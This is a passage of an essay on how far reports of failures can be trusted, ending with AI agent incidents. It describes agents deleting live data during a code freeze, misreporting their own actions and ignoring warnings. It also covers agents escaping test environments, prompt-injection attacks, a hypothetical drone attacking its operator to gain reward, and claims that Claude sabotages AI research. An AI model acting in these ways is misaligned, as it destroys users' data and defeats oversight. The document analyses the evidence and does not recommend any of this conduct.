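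A much larger figure, 66%, often comes up in discussions of eyewitnesses. McKinley and Peterson (2023), in *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity on eyewitness identification performance*, report that witnesses had wrongly identified the innocent suspect in 261 of 397 Innocence Project cases in which DNA evidence cleared a convicted person. This doesn't show what share of all identifications are wrong, because a set of wrongful convictions leaves out every case in which the witness was right. The figure also depends on the mix of crimes. *Lineup fairness* puts the share at 29% among more than 2,200 American exonerations of all kinds. The DNA cases depend unusually often on an eyewitness because they mostly involve crimes such as rape, where the attacker leaves biological traces and the victim has often seen him.

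Psychologists have also argued about whether confident witnesses should be believed more. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, concluded that confidence is a good guide to accuracy if police record it at the first identification and run the line-up under what they call pristine conditions. The line-up must contain only one suspect, who must not stand out. The officer running it must not know who the suspect is and must warn the witness that the culprit may be absent. The broadcaster KPBS described a study of 348 photo line-ups that Houston police ran in 2013, in which witnesses who were more confident at first were also more accurate. Accuracy in real cases can only be estimated, though, because nobody knows for certain which suspects are guilty.

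Wixted and Wells thought that even a confident identification becomes much less reliable when police run the line-up badly. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) replied in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, they used Wixted and Wells's own analyses to argue that confidence can indicate accuracy under poor conditions too. If so, a jury might learn more from how sure the witness was than from how the police ran the line-up. This matters because many real line-ups are run under less than ideal conditions. But the finding covers only the witness's first statement of confidence. Some witnesses who were unsure at the line-up had become certain by the trial, and their certainty helped to convict innocent people.

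### Witnesses to a plane crash

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in Belle Harbor, New York, shortly after take-off, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identified about 354 people who had seen the plane in the air and could describe it. In the NTSB's *Witness Group Factual Report* (2002), 56% of them reported fire on the plane, while 22% said specifically that there was none. Those who reported fire disagreed about where it was, with 83 naming the fuselage, 31 the left wing, 20 the right wing, 16 the right engine, 15 the left engine and 10 the tail.

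NTSB (2004) found that the plane crashed because its vertical tail fin broke off in flight after the first officer's excessive rudder movements overloaded it. Only 39 witnesses (11%) reported seeing part of the tail come off, and another 39 said nothing came off.

Many of the witnesses who reported fire were probably right about the flames. The NTSB concluded that they had most likely seen a fire when fuel first escaped, or the effects of compressor surges, which are disturbances in an engine's airflow that can shoot out flames. But it would have been a mistake to infer from their reports that a fire or a bomb brought the plane down.

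Two of the best-placed witnesses were about five blocks apart, roughly a mile from the crash site. Both heard a bang or boom and saw part of the tail come off. One said the left engine was on fire. The other, who watched for 10 to 15 seconds from a lift 20 feet above the ground, saw no fire in the air. An investigator with only one of these accounts would have been right about the tail but might have been wrong about the fire.

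Some of the disagreement came from the people who collected the accounts. For about 42% of the witnesses, the NTSB had only summaries by the police or the FBI, with no written statement or interview of its own. Two summaries of the same person's account sometimes conflicted, for example about whether the left or the right engine had fallen off. In those cases, investigators recorded only that an engine had separated. Their own questionnaire asked about smoke, fire and falling parts, which may have prompted some people to mention them.

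The NTSB had also published an initial summary in June 2002, two months before the full witness report:

| What witnesses reported | June, 349 accounts | August, about 354 witnesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fire in the air | 52% | 56% |
| No fire | 20% | 22% |
| Something separating from the plane | 57% | 64% |
| Left turn | 18% | 19% |
| Right turn | 18% | 8% |

In June the witnesses seemed evenly split about which way the plane had turned. By August those who mentioned a left turn outnumbered those who mentioned a right turn by more than two to one. The share reporting a right turn had fallen by more than half, although the number of witnesses had hardly changed. Most of this shift was probably due to how investigators sorted the statements.

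### False confessions

Innocent people sometimes confess to crimes, and others tend to believe them, since few people would invent a statement that harms themselves. The Innocence Project, an American organisation that works to free the wrongly convicted, counted 375 DNA exonerations between 1989 and 2020, and 29% of them involved a false confession. As with mistaken identifications, this is a share of known wrongful convictions, so we can't work out from it what fraction of all confessions are false.

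The conditions that produce false confessions are better understood. *The Problem of False Confessions in the Post-DNA World* (Drizin and Leo, 2004) collected 125 proven cases. Where the length of the interrogation was known, it averaged more than 16 hours. About a third of the people who confessed were under 18. Intellectual disability and mental illness also raise the risk, as do interrogators who lie about the evidence or hint that confessing will bring leniency. Under this sort of pressure, an innocent person may see confessing as the quickest way to end the interrogation.

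Some innocent people even come to believe their own confession. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (Kassin and Kiechel, 1996), 75 students typed letters that another person read aloud, after being warned not to touch the ALT key because this would crash the computer. The computer was set to crash after a minute, and the experimenter then accused the student of pressing the key. None of them had, yet 69% signed a confession. When somebody outside the room later asked what had happened, 28% talked as if they had done it, and 9% made up details to fit.

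The experimenters varied how fast the students had to type and whether the person reading the letters claimed to have seen them hit the key. With slow typing and no such witness, 35% signed a confession. With fast typing and a false witness, everyone signed, and 65% appeared to believe they had hit the key. Signing had few consequences for the students, which limits the comparison with murder suspects, but the experiment shows that being unsure what they had done and hearing someone else claim to know both made students more likely to confess.

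The "confession" that a user got from Claude by pressing it about Keeper looks like Kassin and Kiechel's experiment, in that an accuser supplied the story and the witness had no memory of the event. But a language model may give in for different reasons than a person does. Anthropic's disclosure of the June limits is hardly comparable to the experiment, because nobody had yet accused the company of anything.

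### Reported and recorded media use

People misreport their phone use even in surveys that put little pressure on them. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled studies that asked people how much they used digital media and also logged their actual use. Across 66 comparisons with 52,007 participants, the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38.

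The reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use (the square of the correlation). If both measures followed a normal distribution, then in a randomly chosen pair of people, the one who reported more use would also have more logged use about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Parry and colleagues also compared the average self-report with the logged average in 49 cases. The average report was within 5% of the logged average in only three. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so there is no general tendency to correct for. Individuals were presumably further off than these averages, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average.

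The match between self-reports and logs did not detectably differ between phones and social media, or between questions about time spent and questions about number of uses. Questionnaires about problematic use, which ask people whether their habits are excessive or out of control, matched the logs even less well, with a correlation of 0.25. Logs have faults too, as Parry and colleagues acknowledge, but they record behaviour much more directly than memory does.

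The likely reason is that people find it hard to recall frequent acts separately, especially when these are mixed in with everything else they do. Someone who picks up a phone dozens of times a day doesn't remember most of those occasions and has to estimate. A user who says that an AI system "ignores my instructions half the time" is also estimating. The user may remember one failure well and still be far off about how often such failures happen.

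### First reports of drug side effects

A doctor who publishes a single case of a suspected side effect is in a similar position to a user who posts about a misbehaving agent. Usually nobody doubts that the patient fell ill, but the doctor has to work out whether the drug caused it.

Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, followed up such reports 18 years later. He found 52 first alerts to suspected reactions in four leading medical journals from 1963. Five came from deliberate studies, and the other 47 were anecdotes, many of them about a single patient.

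Venning considered 28 of the anecdotes convincing on the evidence available at the time. Half of these described reactions that leave little room for doubt, such as collapse immediately after the dose or damage where the drug was given. The other half had some further support. Five had rechallenge data, meaning that the reaction returned when a patient took the drug again. In eight, existing knowledge of the drug or its close relatives made the reaction plausible. One described five patients who all developed the same rare syndrome after taking degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic.

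That left 19 reports in need of verification. Eighteen years later, researchers had verified seven of them and 12 were still in doubt. Those 12 possible false alarms make up 26% of all 47 anecdotes, or 63% of the 19 that weren't convincing at the start. Venning thought regulators should pay attention to the higher figure, because the doubtful reports are the ones they need help with. The lower figure also relies on the 28 convincing reports, which Venning accepted on their own evidence without an independent check.

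Some of the 12 unverified reactions may be real. Eight were rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, that might occur too seldom for anyone to publish a second case. The other four were common problems, such as hair loss in women taking oral contraceptives. Doctors can only establish whether a drug causes problems like these by comparing large groups of people, which can take a long time. One of the 1963 reports suggested that oral contraceptives could cause heart attacks, and the medical profession took 13 years to generally accept this.

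Doctors often don't follow up such reports. Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, traced 63 suspected reactions that five journals had published in 1997. By 2003 nobody had evaluated 52 of them in any detail, and controlled studies supported only three. Most were neither confirmed nor ruled out, so these figures don't mean that 95% were false alarms. Two drug reference works had still added warnings, the *Medicines Compendium* for 15 of the suspected reactions and the *British National Formulary* for seven. Further research had confirmed only one of the 15 and one of the seven. A doctor who looked up the drug could easily have mistaken the warning for a second source.

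Loke and colleagues concluded that published case reports have limited value. Russmann (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do*, objected that they had judged the reports by the wrong standard. In his view, a case report should raise a suspicion early and cheaply, and other kinds of study should test it. He is right that a lack of follow-up is more the fault of the people who should have done it than of the doctor who wrote the report, but without follow-up readers still cannot tell good warnings from bad ones.

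Computers have since made it easier to identify suspected drug reactions. In disproportionality analysis, researchers search a database of reported side effects for drugs with an unusually large share of reports about one problem. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, reviewed 56 new suspected reactions published from such analyses. Other papers had cited the original studies a median of seven times, but none had confirmed any of the 56, and in one case a later study had found no link. These databases don't record how many people took each drug, so researchers can't use them to calculate how often a reaction occurs.

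### Failures that nobody reports

Most drug reactions never reach the authorities. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had gone to an official reporting scheme. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Even in studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was 85%.

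Hospitals also miss much of the harm that happens inside them. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) reviewed the care of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and found 299 harm events. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had picked up these events, and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the survey covered 266 of the events at 154 hospitals. The hospitals had missed 49% of those, and the inspectors could not tell whether they had caught another 16%.

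Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, and another 18% were of a kind the hospital did not normally record. Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones. Of the events they did capture, medical record reviews flagged 54% and real-time monitoring flagged 40%, so the systems depended heavily on records.

Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the captured events externally, but they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. HHS OIG's earlier *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, which studied patients discharged in 2008, found a capture rate of 14%. It counted only incident reporting systems, while the newer study included other kinds of surveillance, so the difference between the two capture rates doesn't measure how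 much hospitals have improved.

A false alarm is a report of a failure that did not happen, and an omission is a failure that nobody reported. Researchers need cases in which nothing went wrong to measure false alarms, and cases in which something did to measure omissions, so a low rate of one doesn't guarantee a low rate of the other. Doctors seem to be fairly reliable when they publish a well-supported suspicion of a drug reaction, but they and their colleagues leave most reactions unreported. Kitchen smoke alarms have the opposite problem, since they go off when there is no fire but rarely miss a real one.

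Making reporting easier usually reduces omissions but adds false alarms. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja describe this trade-off in drug safety, where authorities now accept reports from patients as well as doctors. Patients notice things that doctors miss, but they often can't give a diagnosis or a full medical history. Better records can reduce both kinds of error, because staff can use them to find events that nobody reported and reject reports that don't match them.

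Omissions also make a given report less likely to be true. In the million-user example, half of the 10 affected users reported the failure. If only 6% did, as in the median study of drug reactions, the expected number of true reports would fall from 5 to 0.6. There would still be about 10 false ones, so the probability that a given report is true would drop from 1/3 to about 6%. Learning that a user reported nothing would make it only 6% less likely that the user had suffered the failure. For each true report, there would be about 16 failures that nobody reported.

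### What carries over to AI

None of these witnesses was watching an AI system, so their error rates are only a rough starting point. Venning's figures suggest that a first report has a 37% to 74% chance of being right about the cause, before the reader considers its details. The chance is probably lower for a social media post, because doctors wrote most of Venning's reports and journal editors selected them for publication. Bug reports about ordinary software are a closer comparison to reports about AI systems.

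The reasons for these errors apply to reports about AI systems better than the error rates do. A user's first description of a failure deserves more weight than a later, more certain version, as does a witness's first statement at a line-up. Venning's signs of a sound report also have rough equivalents for AI systems. A file that disappears right after an agent runs a delete command is like a patient who collapses right after a dose, and a failure that returns when the user repeats the task is like a reaction that returns when the patient takes the drug again.

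Many users of AI systems can consult a transcript, which gives them a large advantage over most of these witnesses. Parry and colleagues' participants and the people who watched Flight 587 relied on memory. Kozloski's timeline of Keeper's case came from work logs and code history, so the error rates of human memory are a poor guide to its accuracy. They are a better guide to the accuracy of Schirano's claim that Claude interferes with AI research at every stage, unless he based it on a count.

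The share of AI failures that users don't report is harder to estimate. Hospital staff must record harm, and they still record only half of it. Users of an AI system have no such duty and may never notice a subtle failure, but they often have more to gain from a public complaint than hospital staff do from an incident report. The omission rate for AI failures could therefore be higher or lower than the medical rates. The medical figures are also a poor guide to how reliably a company describes its own product, for which industry-funded research is a better comparison.

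The largest gap in this research is that none of it measured how often people are right about why somebody did something. Line-ups test whether a witness can recognise a person, and the drug studies test whether a doctor has found the right cause. The research therefore offers no starting figure for a claim about motive, such as "Claude intentionally sabotaged our model."

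## How well do reports of software and AI failures hold up when checked?

Bug reports resemble complaints about AI systems more closely than line-up identifications or drug reaction reports do. Software projects also tend to keep bug reports and the developers' decision on each one, so researchers can check how many reports were right.

### Bug reports in ordinary software

Herzig and colleagues (2013) reread 7,401 reports from five software projects. According to *On the feasibility of automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* (2020), a third of the reports labelled as defects did not describe a defect. Many of these were requests for new features or better documentation.

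*Problems with SZZ and Features* (2019) repeated the exercise with 11,295 reports labelled "bug" that developers had linked to a code change. In the median project, 42.3% of them were mislabelled, even though developers had acted on each one. The opposite mistake was much rarer. Herzig's data suggested that between 0.4% and 3.5% of reports with other labels were really bugs, and a random sample of 1,833 such reports in the later study gave a consistent result.

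Probably few of these reporters made anything up. Someone who files a missing feature as a bug may describe accurately what the software does but disagree with its developers about what it should do. Some of the complaints about Claude are like this, since a user can see a "guardrail" as a fault when the developer considers it a precaution.

Developers usually begin by trying to reproduce the reported failure. *Works For Me! Characterizing Non-reproducible Bug Reports* (Erfani Joorabchi, Mirzaaghaei and Mesbah, 2014) examined 188,319 reports from six projects, leaving out those that developers had rejected as invalid or duplicates. Developers had marked 17% of them as non-reproducible at some point. The share ranged from 4% at a commercial app company to 28% for the Firefox browser.

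It would be easy to read "non-reproducible" as "false", but the reasons for the label suggest otherwise. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues read 1,643 of these reports along with the discussion under each:

| Why nobody could reproduce the failure | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Another fix had probably already removed it | 45% |
| The reporter's setup differed, for instance in its browser extensions | 24% |
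| The report gave too little detail | 14% |
| The reporter and the developers expected different behaviour | 12% |
| The failure came and went unpredictably | 3% |
| Other reasons, including mistakes by the reporter | 2% |

In the cases in the first, second and fifth rows, which total 72%, something had probably gone wrong on the reporter's machine. Yet developers later marked only 3% of all the non-reproducible reports as fixed. Developers seldom check a report again after it fails the first check, and occasionally this does harm. Erfani Joorabchi and colleagues mention a man who told Facebook that anyone could post on other users' walls. Facebook's engineers replied that his report lacked the technical detail they needed, and he then exposed the flaw publicly.

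### AI-written reports to curl

curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay people who found security holes in it. In 2025 its maintainers had to check more and more "AI slop", reports written with AI that described a hole in convincing technical language when there wasn't one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, put these at 30% to 70% of submissions in a set of slides, but said the exact rate was hard to assess. He began requiring reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. curl ended the payments at the start of February 2026.

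By April the slop had almost gone. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that nearly every report still involved AI but that most were now very good. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. Better models may explain the change, or the lack of a reward may have put off people who were only after money. Both happened within a few months, so curl's figures can't separate their effects.

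Even in this good period, about five in six reports did not lead to a confirmed vulnerability. Some were duplicates, and a growing share identified ordinary bugs that the reporters had mistaken for security holes. Professional audits also yielded few confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's email *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026 describes a week-long review by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models. The review produced 22 issues, one of which curl was treating as a confirmed vulnerability. A month earlier, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's team agreed with one, classed another as an ordinary bug, and found that the documentation already covered the behaviour in the other three.

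People who report problems to curl are often right that the program does something odd, but they are often wrong about how serious it is. A user who finds unwanted code in Claude's output and calls it sabotage may be making a similar mistake.

### Therac-25

So far the developers have mostly been right to be sceptical. But the early reports about the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with radiation, were right, and the manufacturer dismissed them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the case in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and several of them died.

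The first known victim, in Georgia, told the technician that the machine had burned her. The hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), whether a machine failure could explain her injury, and AECL said it could not. After an overdose in Ontario that July, AECL's engineers failed to reproduce the fault. They guessed that a switch had caused it and modified the switch. When a hospital in Washington State reported a patient with a strange pattern of burns, AECL replied that no malfunction or operator error could have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

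In March 1986, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, badly burned a patient and displayed the error "Malfunction 54". Engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce the error, and the hospital put the machine back into use. Four days later it overdosed another man. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then had the operator repeat her steps until the error came back. It depended on her speed, because the software could miss a correction to the prescription if she made it within about eight seconds. AECL's engineers still couldn't reproduce the error until Hager told them to type faster.

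AECL's earlier tests provided almost no evidence about whether the machine was faulty, because someone who types slowly won't see the error whether or not the fault exists. A failed attempt to reproduce the error therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1, but AECL treated it as though it cleared the machine. Hospitals were also reporting separate injuries to people who mostly knew nothing of each other, and such independent agreement should quickly raise the probability of a fault. But only AECL was receiving all the reports, and it told each hospital that there were no others.

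This case shows that a failed reproduction is weak evidence against a report unless the tester has recreated the conditions that matter. It can't show how often manufacturers are wrong to dismiss reports, since it is famous because the reports turned out to be true.

### Rebuilding reported AI failures

AI agents are harder to test than a radiation machine, because the same model may delete a file in one run and leave it alone in the next. The largest attempt to test them so far is ROGUE-AI, a Texas A&M University project described in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers collected public reports of incidents in which an agent did harm through its tools, then rebuilt many of the incidents offline and gave current models the same tasks.

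In a first check against the most detailed source available for each, 168 of 253 reports matched as recorded. Another 76 matched after a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model name. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

Comparison with the most detailed source confirmed 96% of the reports and contradicted under 1%. But that source could be a company's own post-mortem, a researcher's disclosure or just the victim's account, and a news story can match a user's post even if the user was wrong. The comparison therefore mainly tests whether information was passed on accurately, and 30% of the records needed correcting. Some of those errors may have come from the AI agents that compiled the records rather than from the press.

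Wang and colleagues then kept the 199 verified incidents in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm. Of these, 29 rested on news reports alone. They grouped the 199 by setting and cause, prioritised those with the strongest evidence, and rebuilt 96 in 108 replications.

Each replication comes with a matched control, a copy of the situation that differs only in the suspected cause. If a report blames a database that the agent's tests shared with a live website, the control gives the tests a temporary database and leaves everything else alone. For any model, the effect of the blamed cause is then:

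effect = share of runs with harm when the cause is present − share of runs with harm when it is absent

GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, caused harm in 64 of 357 runs when the blamed cause was present and in 1 of 549 when it was absent, so the cause raised the rate of harm by almost 18 percentage points. Across five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, harm occurred in 18% to 33% of runs with the cause and in at most 1% without it. A program checked for harm by inspecting the files, payments and messages after each run. It did not use the agent's own account, because agents often misreport what they did.

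### The Replit deletion

Wang and colleagues' main example is an incident from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, who runs the business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. Gizmodo reports that on the eighth day he accused it of deleting his company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database looked empty.

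The following Monday, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and confirmed that the agent had deleted the data. His admission, like Anthropic's about the June limits, went against the company's interest, so the claim that the deletion happened is about as well supported as any in this field.

In the rebuilt version, a user reports a broken search function in a demo application and the agent has to fix it during a code freeze. The project's notes mention that the tests and the live site share a database. The tests recreate a table each time they run, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database.

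Before testing any model, the team ran two scripts through both versions. The setup passed only if a reckless script destroyed the records in the first version but did no harm in the control, and a careful one did no harm in either. The team then used a model from a different company to check that an agent doing the job normally would encounter the danger, and that nobody had added pressure or hints missing from the original report.

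The models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. The rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped them in six main runs or in 60 repetitions. In the same test setup, GPT-5.6-sol wiped them in none of three runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash must have wiped them in most of their runs for the average to reach about half. The team also tested two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both asked for permission first and lost nothing in three runs each.

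The data loss also happens differently in the replication, where the agent runs an ordinary test without realising what the test will delete. In Lemkin's screenshots, the agent sees an apparently empty database and runs an unauthorised command. The replication supports the claim that sharing a database with the live site is dangerous, but it doesn't show whether the original agent "panicked". The only evidence for that is what the agent itself told Lemkin.

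### Supported, suggestive and failed replications

The headline figure from ROGUE-AI is that it reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its replications. This needs some unpacking, because one harmful run by one model is enough to count. The results from the five main models are more modest:

| Result | What happened | Replications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | Harm was clearly more common with the blamed cause than without it | 32 |
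| Suggestive | The blamed cause led to some harm, but chance could explain the difference | 23 |
| Not reproduced | No run with the blamed cause led to harm | 51 |
| No control | Harm occurred, but no control run finished | 2 |

Only 30% of the replications were supported, and almost half produced no harm at first. Even if 15 runs produce no harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 20%, so these results don't rule out the failure.

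The team retried the 51 reports that had failed to replicate. Older or weaker models produced the harm in 23 of them without any changes to the replication. One was a \$441,000 transfer from a cryptocurrency wallet, which the small model Llama-3.1-8B repeated. Such reports may have been accurate when they appeared but describe a mistake that newer models rarely make. Another 16 replicated after the team changed the setup, for example by giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the report had left out. No model reproduced the remaining 12.

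Successes found by adjusting an experiment until it works deserve less weight than those from the main runs, because each new attempt is another chance to succeed by luck. Wang and colleagues did limit the kinds of change they would accept, and they made each change to the controls as well. They also looked for faults in replications that had worked. Seven of these, including five classed as supported, had no control that differed from the original only in the blamed cause.

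One of the most consistent results came from a user's bug report about Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office tasks. When Apple's iCloud moves a file to the cloud, it sometimes leaves an empty placeholder on the computer. Cowork had copied these placeholders to a new folder and then deleted the originals. Codex CLI and Claude Code both made the same mistake in every run, and neither lost any files in the control. Lemkin's report of the Replit deletion was much more famous but held up less consistently.

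Seven of the 12 permanent failures involved destroyed files or cloud systems. Their reports included the harmful command but little about what led up to it, so the builders had to guess. In the other five, no model took the harmful step. Three involved agents escaping a test environment when nothing in the task gave them a reason to. The other two were attacks that used instructions hidden in something the agent read, and the model tested on them recognised the attack and refused.

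### Why the agents did it

A harmful run doesn't show why the agent took the harmful step, so the team changed one thing at a time in cases where the models nearly always failed. When they added a note stating the danger and its consequence, such as "the tests drop the production database", Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 run in 40. The other models also improved, though some still caused harm in up to 62% of runs. An unrelated note of the same length left the harm rate between 83% and 98%.

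The team also replayed the decisive step of 208 harmful runs with small edits and found a cause in 118. In 94 of those 118, the task had asked for the step or the agent had never seen the danger. In 42 other runs, 37 of them by Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent had been shown the warning and went ahead anyway.

In most of the deletions with a known cause, the agent was doing as asked and missed something, so hostile intent isn't needed to explain them. The 42 runs are harder to interpret. An agent that ignores a warning may not have understood it, or may have put finishing the task first, and replaying the step can't distinguish these explanations from hostile intent.

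### What a rebuild can show

The rate of harm in the controls was near zero largely by design, because the builders checked in advance that even a reckless agent could do no harm in them. The controls do guard against blaming the shared database for harm that the agent would have done anyway. But they only test what happens without the shared database, and don't test other possible causes. Lemkin's agent, for example, also had a password for the live database, which it arguably should never have had. A control that removed the password might have prevented the loss just as well.

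AI agents did most of the checking, too. Claude models compared the reports with their sources, and people reviewed only the cases the agents could not settle. In a test of the review process, the reviewing model and the automatic checks caught all eight faulty builds but also rejected 11 of 18 sound ones. In another test, GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the originals. The overall rates of harm were almost the same, at 11 of 30 runs and 11 of 33. But five of the 11 incidents repeated in one version and not the other, so agreement was hardly better than chance. With three runs per version, some of that disagreement is bound to be luck. The overall rates therefore look more trustworthy than the verdict on any one report.

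The sample also favours reports that were likely to be true. Wang and colleagues dropped contradicted and unconfirmed reports, and from the rest they preferred incidents that a company had explained or confirmed. An anonymous post with no logs would have had little chance of being included, so the 89% figure can't be applied to everything people post about AI agents.

Even a perfect rebuild of an incident shows only that the reported cause could produce the harm. The factory that Curveball invented also worked when contractors built it. To treat a successful rebuild as evidence that the event happened, one would need to know how often rebuilds of plausible but invented incidents also succeed. If rebuilds succeeded for 89% of true reports and 80% of plausible inventions (the second figure is made up), a success would have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which is very weak evidence.

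Successfully reproducing a failure is more useful when people agree that it happened but disagree about the cause. This is true of the Replit case, because Masad had confirmed the deletion, and of Keeper's, if its exhibits are genuine. In Keeper's case, someone could give Claude the same instructions and code with and without the rule about protected traits, and compare how often the preferences disappear.

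### Two reports that failed

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's published summary, he described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites. In this account, a human operator sometimes refused permission to strike, so the drone killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to reach it.

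The story spread around the world within days. The Air Force denied that it had run any such simulation, and Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke". He said it had been a thought experiment, and that nobody had needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

Hamilton would have seemed a credible witness because he had a relevant job, spoke under his own name at a professional event, and gave a detailed account. His story also matched a danger that AI researchers had discussed for years, in which a system finds an unwanted way to score points, so it was easy to believe whether or not it had happened. Recreating the simulation would not have shown that the story was false, since a simulated drone trained with those rewards might well attack its operator. Only someone who knew what tests the Air Force had run could say that this one had never taken place. The correction also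 relies on the word of Hamilton and his employer, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying the story. Still, there seems little reason to believe a claim after its only source has withdrawn it.

The second story is one of two that ROGUE-AI found to conflict with their sources. Tom's Hardware ran a headline saying that an unsupervised AI agent had reportedly deleted a television show's entire edit weeks before release. Wang and colleagues report that the broadcaster of the Swedish show investigated and blamed human error.

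The drone story was wrong about the event itself, while the Swedish story seems to have been wrong about the cause. An editor who found the folder empty could confirm that the files were gone, but not who or what had deleted them. The broadcaster's finding of "human error" is a self-report, though an organisation that wanted to protect itself would probably have preferred to blame the software. The phrase could mean that a person deleted the files, or that a person gave an agent access it should not have had. In the second case, the headline was partly right.

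### What incident databases contain

Many people come across these stories in an incident database, a public collection of reported AI failures compiled mostly from the press. One of the largest, the AI Incident Database, was inspired by the databases that help airlines learn from crashes. Aviation has professional investigators, whereas the AI database relies on volunteers who submit links and editors who review them. It defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" implicating an AI system, so an entry records that somebody made an allegation.

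Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database when they downloaded it in March 2025. Each incident had between 1 and 58 reports, with an average of about five, but a few heavily covered incidents can raise an average even if many have only one report. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, confirm that a single report is enough for an entry.

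An incident with several reports can still depend on a single source. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, on the Replit deletion, collects five press articles. Their opening lines mostly credit Lemkin, with phrases such as "has claimed" and "according to tech entrepreneur". All five articles are based on his posts and Replit's reply, so the share of entries that depend on a single source must be higher than the share with a single report.

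The number of reports an incident gets depends on how good the story is. The page for Incident 1152 also links to a similar case, in which Google's Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files. That case has one report, while a security robot that drove into a fountain in 2017 has 29 reports. The robot story was funnier, though more people presumably care about losing their files.

Developers seldom add their side. Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new incidents had received a response since the database began recording responses in 2023. Of the 163 reports tagged "response", five met the database's own definition of a response, and none of those had enough technical detail for other developers to learn from. Sometimes a response settles the main question, as Masad's did. Without one, an entry generally contains the accuser's version and journalists' interpretations of it.

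Databases can introduce errors of their own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies news stories. The monitor's AI-generated entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), refers to "permanent data loss". Gizmodo reported that the agent told Lemkin he could not recover the database, but that he eventually retrieved it himself. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

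These databases can't reliably show how fast AI failures are increasing or which company's products fail most. ROGUE-AI's catalogue has 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but more people were also using them and more journalists were looking for stories. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many times agents did the same tasks safely. Databases of drug side effects have the same problem.

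Even what counts as one incident varies. Paeth and colleagues explain that when a fault in a popular chatbot harms thousands of people in the same way, editors must decide whether to count one incident or thousands. Their database groups very similar incidents under the first known case. It is also hard to count a Dutch scandal in which an algorithm helped to wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud, because it went on for years and nobody can say exactly when it began or ended.

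Incident counts are also an unreliable way to compare companies. Anthropic appears in 53 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, OpenAI in 50 and Google in 22. The researchers suggest that these figures probably reflect the size and openness of each company's user base. The Anthropic and OpenAI totals also include failures from the companies' own safety evaluations, which a more secretive developer could have kept private.

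## How far can developers' accounts of their own systems be trusted?

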